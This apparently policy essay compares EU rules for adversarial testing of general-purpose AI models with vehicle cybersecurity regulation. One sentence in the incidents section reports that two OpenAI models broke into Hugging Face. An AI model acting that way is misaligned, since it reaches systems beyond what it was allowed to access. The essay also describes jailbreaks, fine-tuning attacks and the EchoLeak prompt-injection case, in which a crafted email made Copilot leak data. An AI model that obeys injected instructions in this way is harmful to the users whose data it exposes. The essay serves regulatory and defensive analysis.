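Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", which are broadly those that match or exceed the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

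The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

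The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. (A fine-tuning attack trains the model further to remove its safeguards.) Providers must test the safeguards with at least state-of-the-art techniques and take account of any cases where someone has already got around them. The Code doesn't set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

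ETSI's standard for AI systems in general requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks. Developers must also test the systems before release as part of a security assessment. The standard does not specify which attacks to test against or what counts as a pass, so the duty is as hard to verify as a rule that a car "shall be robust".

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, may be easier to check. It supports the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems and not general-purpose models as such. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has sections on choosing relevant attacks, on what the attacker knows and on acceptance criteria, all of which a checkable requirement needs. It offers no guarantee "against all possible attacks", which is realistic. Its listed publication date is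 January 2027.

### The two systems compared

UN Regulation No. 155 and the Code both rely on the company's own risk assessment, but they differ on several practical points:

| Point | Vehicles: UN No. 155 | General-purpose models: the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the threats | Annex 5 lists threats; the manufacturer adds other relevant risks | The Code names four risks; the provider adds others |
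| Process or performance | Audit of processes and documents, with sample tests | Tests of the model against limits the provider sets |
| Who tests | The manufacturer, then the authority or a technical service | The provider and, usually, independent evaluators |
| Reporting | At least once a year | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of a model's role in a serious incident |
| Updates | The manufacturer notifies the authority of relevant changes | The provider reassesses before releasing a change that undermines its safety argument |

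The Code is stricter than UL 4600 about who does the testing. It defines independent evaluators as people with no financial or managerial dependence on the provider. Under UL 4600, the assessor of a vehicle's safety case may be an employee. Under the Code, a provider can do without outside evaluators only if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

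After release, the provider must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. UN Regulation No. 155 gives no comparable protection to researchers who test cars.

Public bodies also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute tries to break the safeguards of leading models, largely by agreement with their developers. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then. The team is small, but there is no public record of any vehicle approval authority attacking a car's cameras.

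In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, whereas an AI provider only has to give the AI Office a report on its model by the time of release. In this respect, the rules on models are more like American self-certification than European type approval. After release, the Commission can require safeguards, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a spokesperson said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

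### Incidents and updates

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A provider has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was involved. It must later analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that someone circumvented, whereas American crash reports have no field for tampering.

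A jailbreak that harms nobody doesn't trigger these deadlines, just as a car that brakes for a phantom on an empty street may not appear in any crash report. The Code handles such cases better than most vehicle rules do, because it can require the provider to update its report on the model after a near miss.

Reporting deadlines don't ensure that regulators hear of an incident first. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yicai (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By November,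 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response.

The Code's main test for an update is whether it materially undermines the provider's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If it does, the provider must finish a new assessment before releasing the update. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. ETSI recommends, but does not require, treating a major update as a new version that needs new security tests.

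Both are more useful than the Chinese vehicle rule that lets a manufacturer switch to a different perception network without a new cybersecurity test. But the provider judges whether a change is material, and a small change in training can unintentionally weaken a safeguard. Rerunning old jailbreaks after every update would take little effort and catch some of these errors.

### A threat between two teams may have no owner

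Safety and security engineers at a car company can each treat altered road signs as the other team's responsibility. Under the Code, an AI provider's safety team can't leave jailbreaks to the security team, because the Code treats them as a test of safety measures and limits its separate security duties to theft of the model and unauthorised access or release.

Indirect prompt injection is more likely to go unaddressed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since patched it. This attack doesn't involve stealing the model, so the Code's security duties would not obviously apply. Its safety duties apply to systemic risks, and one company's leaked emails are probably not a systemic risk.

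The Code also covers models, not the products built on them, although providers must consider foreseeable products when they assess risk. The company that builds an email assistant might expect the model's provider to stop injected instructions, while the provider expects the assistant to filter its emails. ETSI partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to tell operators about threats the developers can't resolve, and operators to tell users. The vehicle experience suggests also requiring operators to confirm that they have taken responsibility for these threats, because operators might not read a warning.

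### Examples tend to become the whole requirement

The dispute over satellite navigation suggested that the examples in Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 can matter more than its general clauses. An assessor can check a list in a few days, but assessing compliance with an open-ended duty takes expertise and more time.

The Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for others, but they run that search themselves. The Code gives only jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of attacks on safeguards, not prompt injection.

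ETSI's examples are narrower still. Its provision on threat modelling names data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about the training data, but not jailbreaks or prompt injection. The general duty to withstand adversarial attacks covers both, but an auditor who worked only from the examples would miss them, as an assessor working from Annex 5 would miss altered road signs.

The lists should stay, because they work well for the threats they contain. But the rules should also require the independent evaluators to try at least one kind of attack that isn't on the list, and to report which one they chose.

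### A sound process is not a resistant product

A certificate for a car company's cybersecurity processes doesn't show that its cameras resist altered signs, because a company with good procedures can still underestimate a threat. The Code is stronger because providers have to test the model itself. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. But providers set their own risk limits and judge whether the model stays within them. Uuk summarises a November 2026 open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims.

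More precise threat models would make verification easier. For model theft, the Code describes one type of attacker in unusual detail, as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For jailbreaks, providers must match the abilities of the relevant "misuse actors", but the Code gives no figures. One provider could test against an amateur and another against a well-funded laboratory, and both could report that their safeguards held.

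A fixed definition of the attacker would go out of date as tools improve, which is a fair reason for the Code to refer to the state of the art instead. But under that standard, nobody can say clearly when a provider has failed. The AI Office could publish a definition of the minimum attacker and revise it every six months, when many of the model reports are already due.

### Duties that wait for later rules can stay empty

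The AI Act's robustness duty can apply to cars only through later vehicle rules, which have no deadline. Article 55 avoids this problem because it applies directly to providers. It took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it, and the Code supplied the detail while formal standards were still missing. For high-risk AI systems, the EU instead postponed the duties themselves, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

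Direct duties require companies to comply before they know exactly what regulators expect. That uncertainty is expensive for car manufacturers because their development cycles last several years. A deadline for the detailed rules would reduce the uncertainty while keeping the duty in force.

### Where the comparison fails

A speed-limit sign has a correct reading, and a car has a limited set of tasks, so testers can define failure as exceeding the legal limit by 10 mph. No single definition of failure covers everything a general-purpose model does. The same answer about a toxic chemical may help both a safety officer and a poisoner. Testers can still define failure for a particular danger, such as giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent, but passing a test for that danger reveals little about the model's other uses.

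The attacker's position is even more different. Someone who alters a sign has to go to it, and may be seen. Anyone with an internet connection can send text to a public model, and a program can send thousands of versions. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in 10,000. Someone who puts up 20 altered signs has about a 0.2% chance of at least one success, while a program that sends 50,000 prompts has a 99.3% chance. An attacker can also search for sign patterns on a computer, but still has to put up the sign. A failure rate that might be tolerable for a car could therefore be too high for a model, unless the provider detects the attempts and blocks the account. ETSI requires controls against attacks through a model's programming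 interface and gives rate limits as an example.

The person who jailbreaks a model is usually its user. ISO 21448 doesn't count use intended to cause harm as misuse, which makes some sense for a car whose driver wants to arrive safely. If rules on general-purpose models copied that exclusion, they would fail to cover one of the main threats.

Providers have an advantage over car manufacturers when they run the model on their own computers. They can see the prompts, notice a new jailbreak and change the safeguards for every user at once. A car manufacturer may never learn that someone put tape on a sign. The provider loses this advantage if it lets people download the model. A recall can stop further distribution, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

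Limits on what a deceived system can do carry over from vehicles to general-purpose AI better than tests of the model alone. A car that rejects sudden large increases in the speed limit is less dangerous when an attacker fools it, and so is an email assistant that needs the user's approval to send messages to new addresses. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. But such limits can't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, so the model's resistance to jailbreaks matters much more there.
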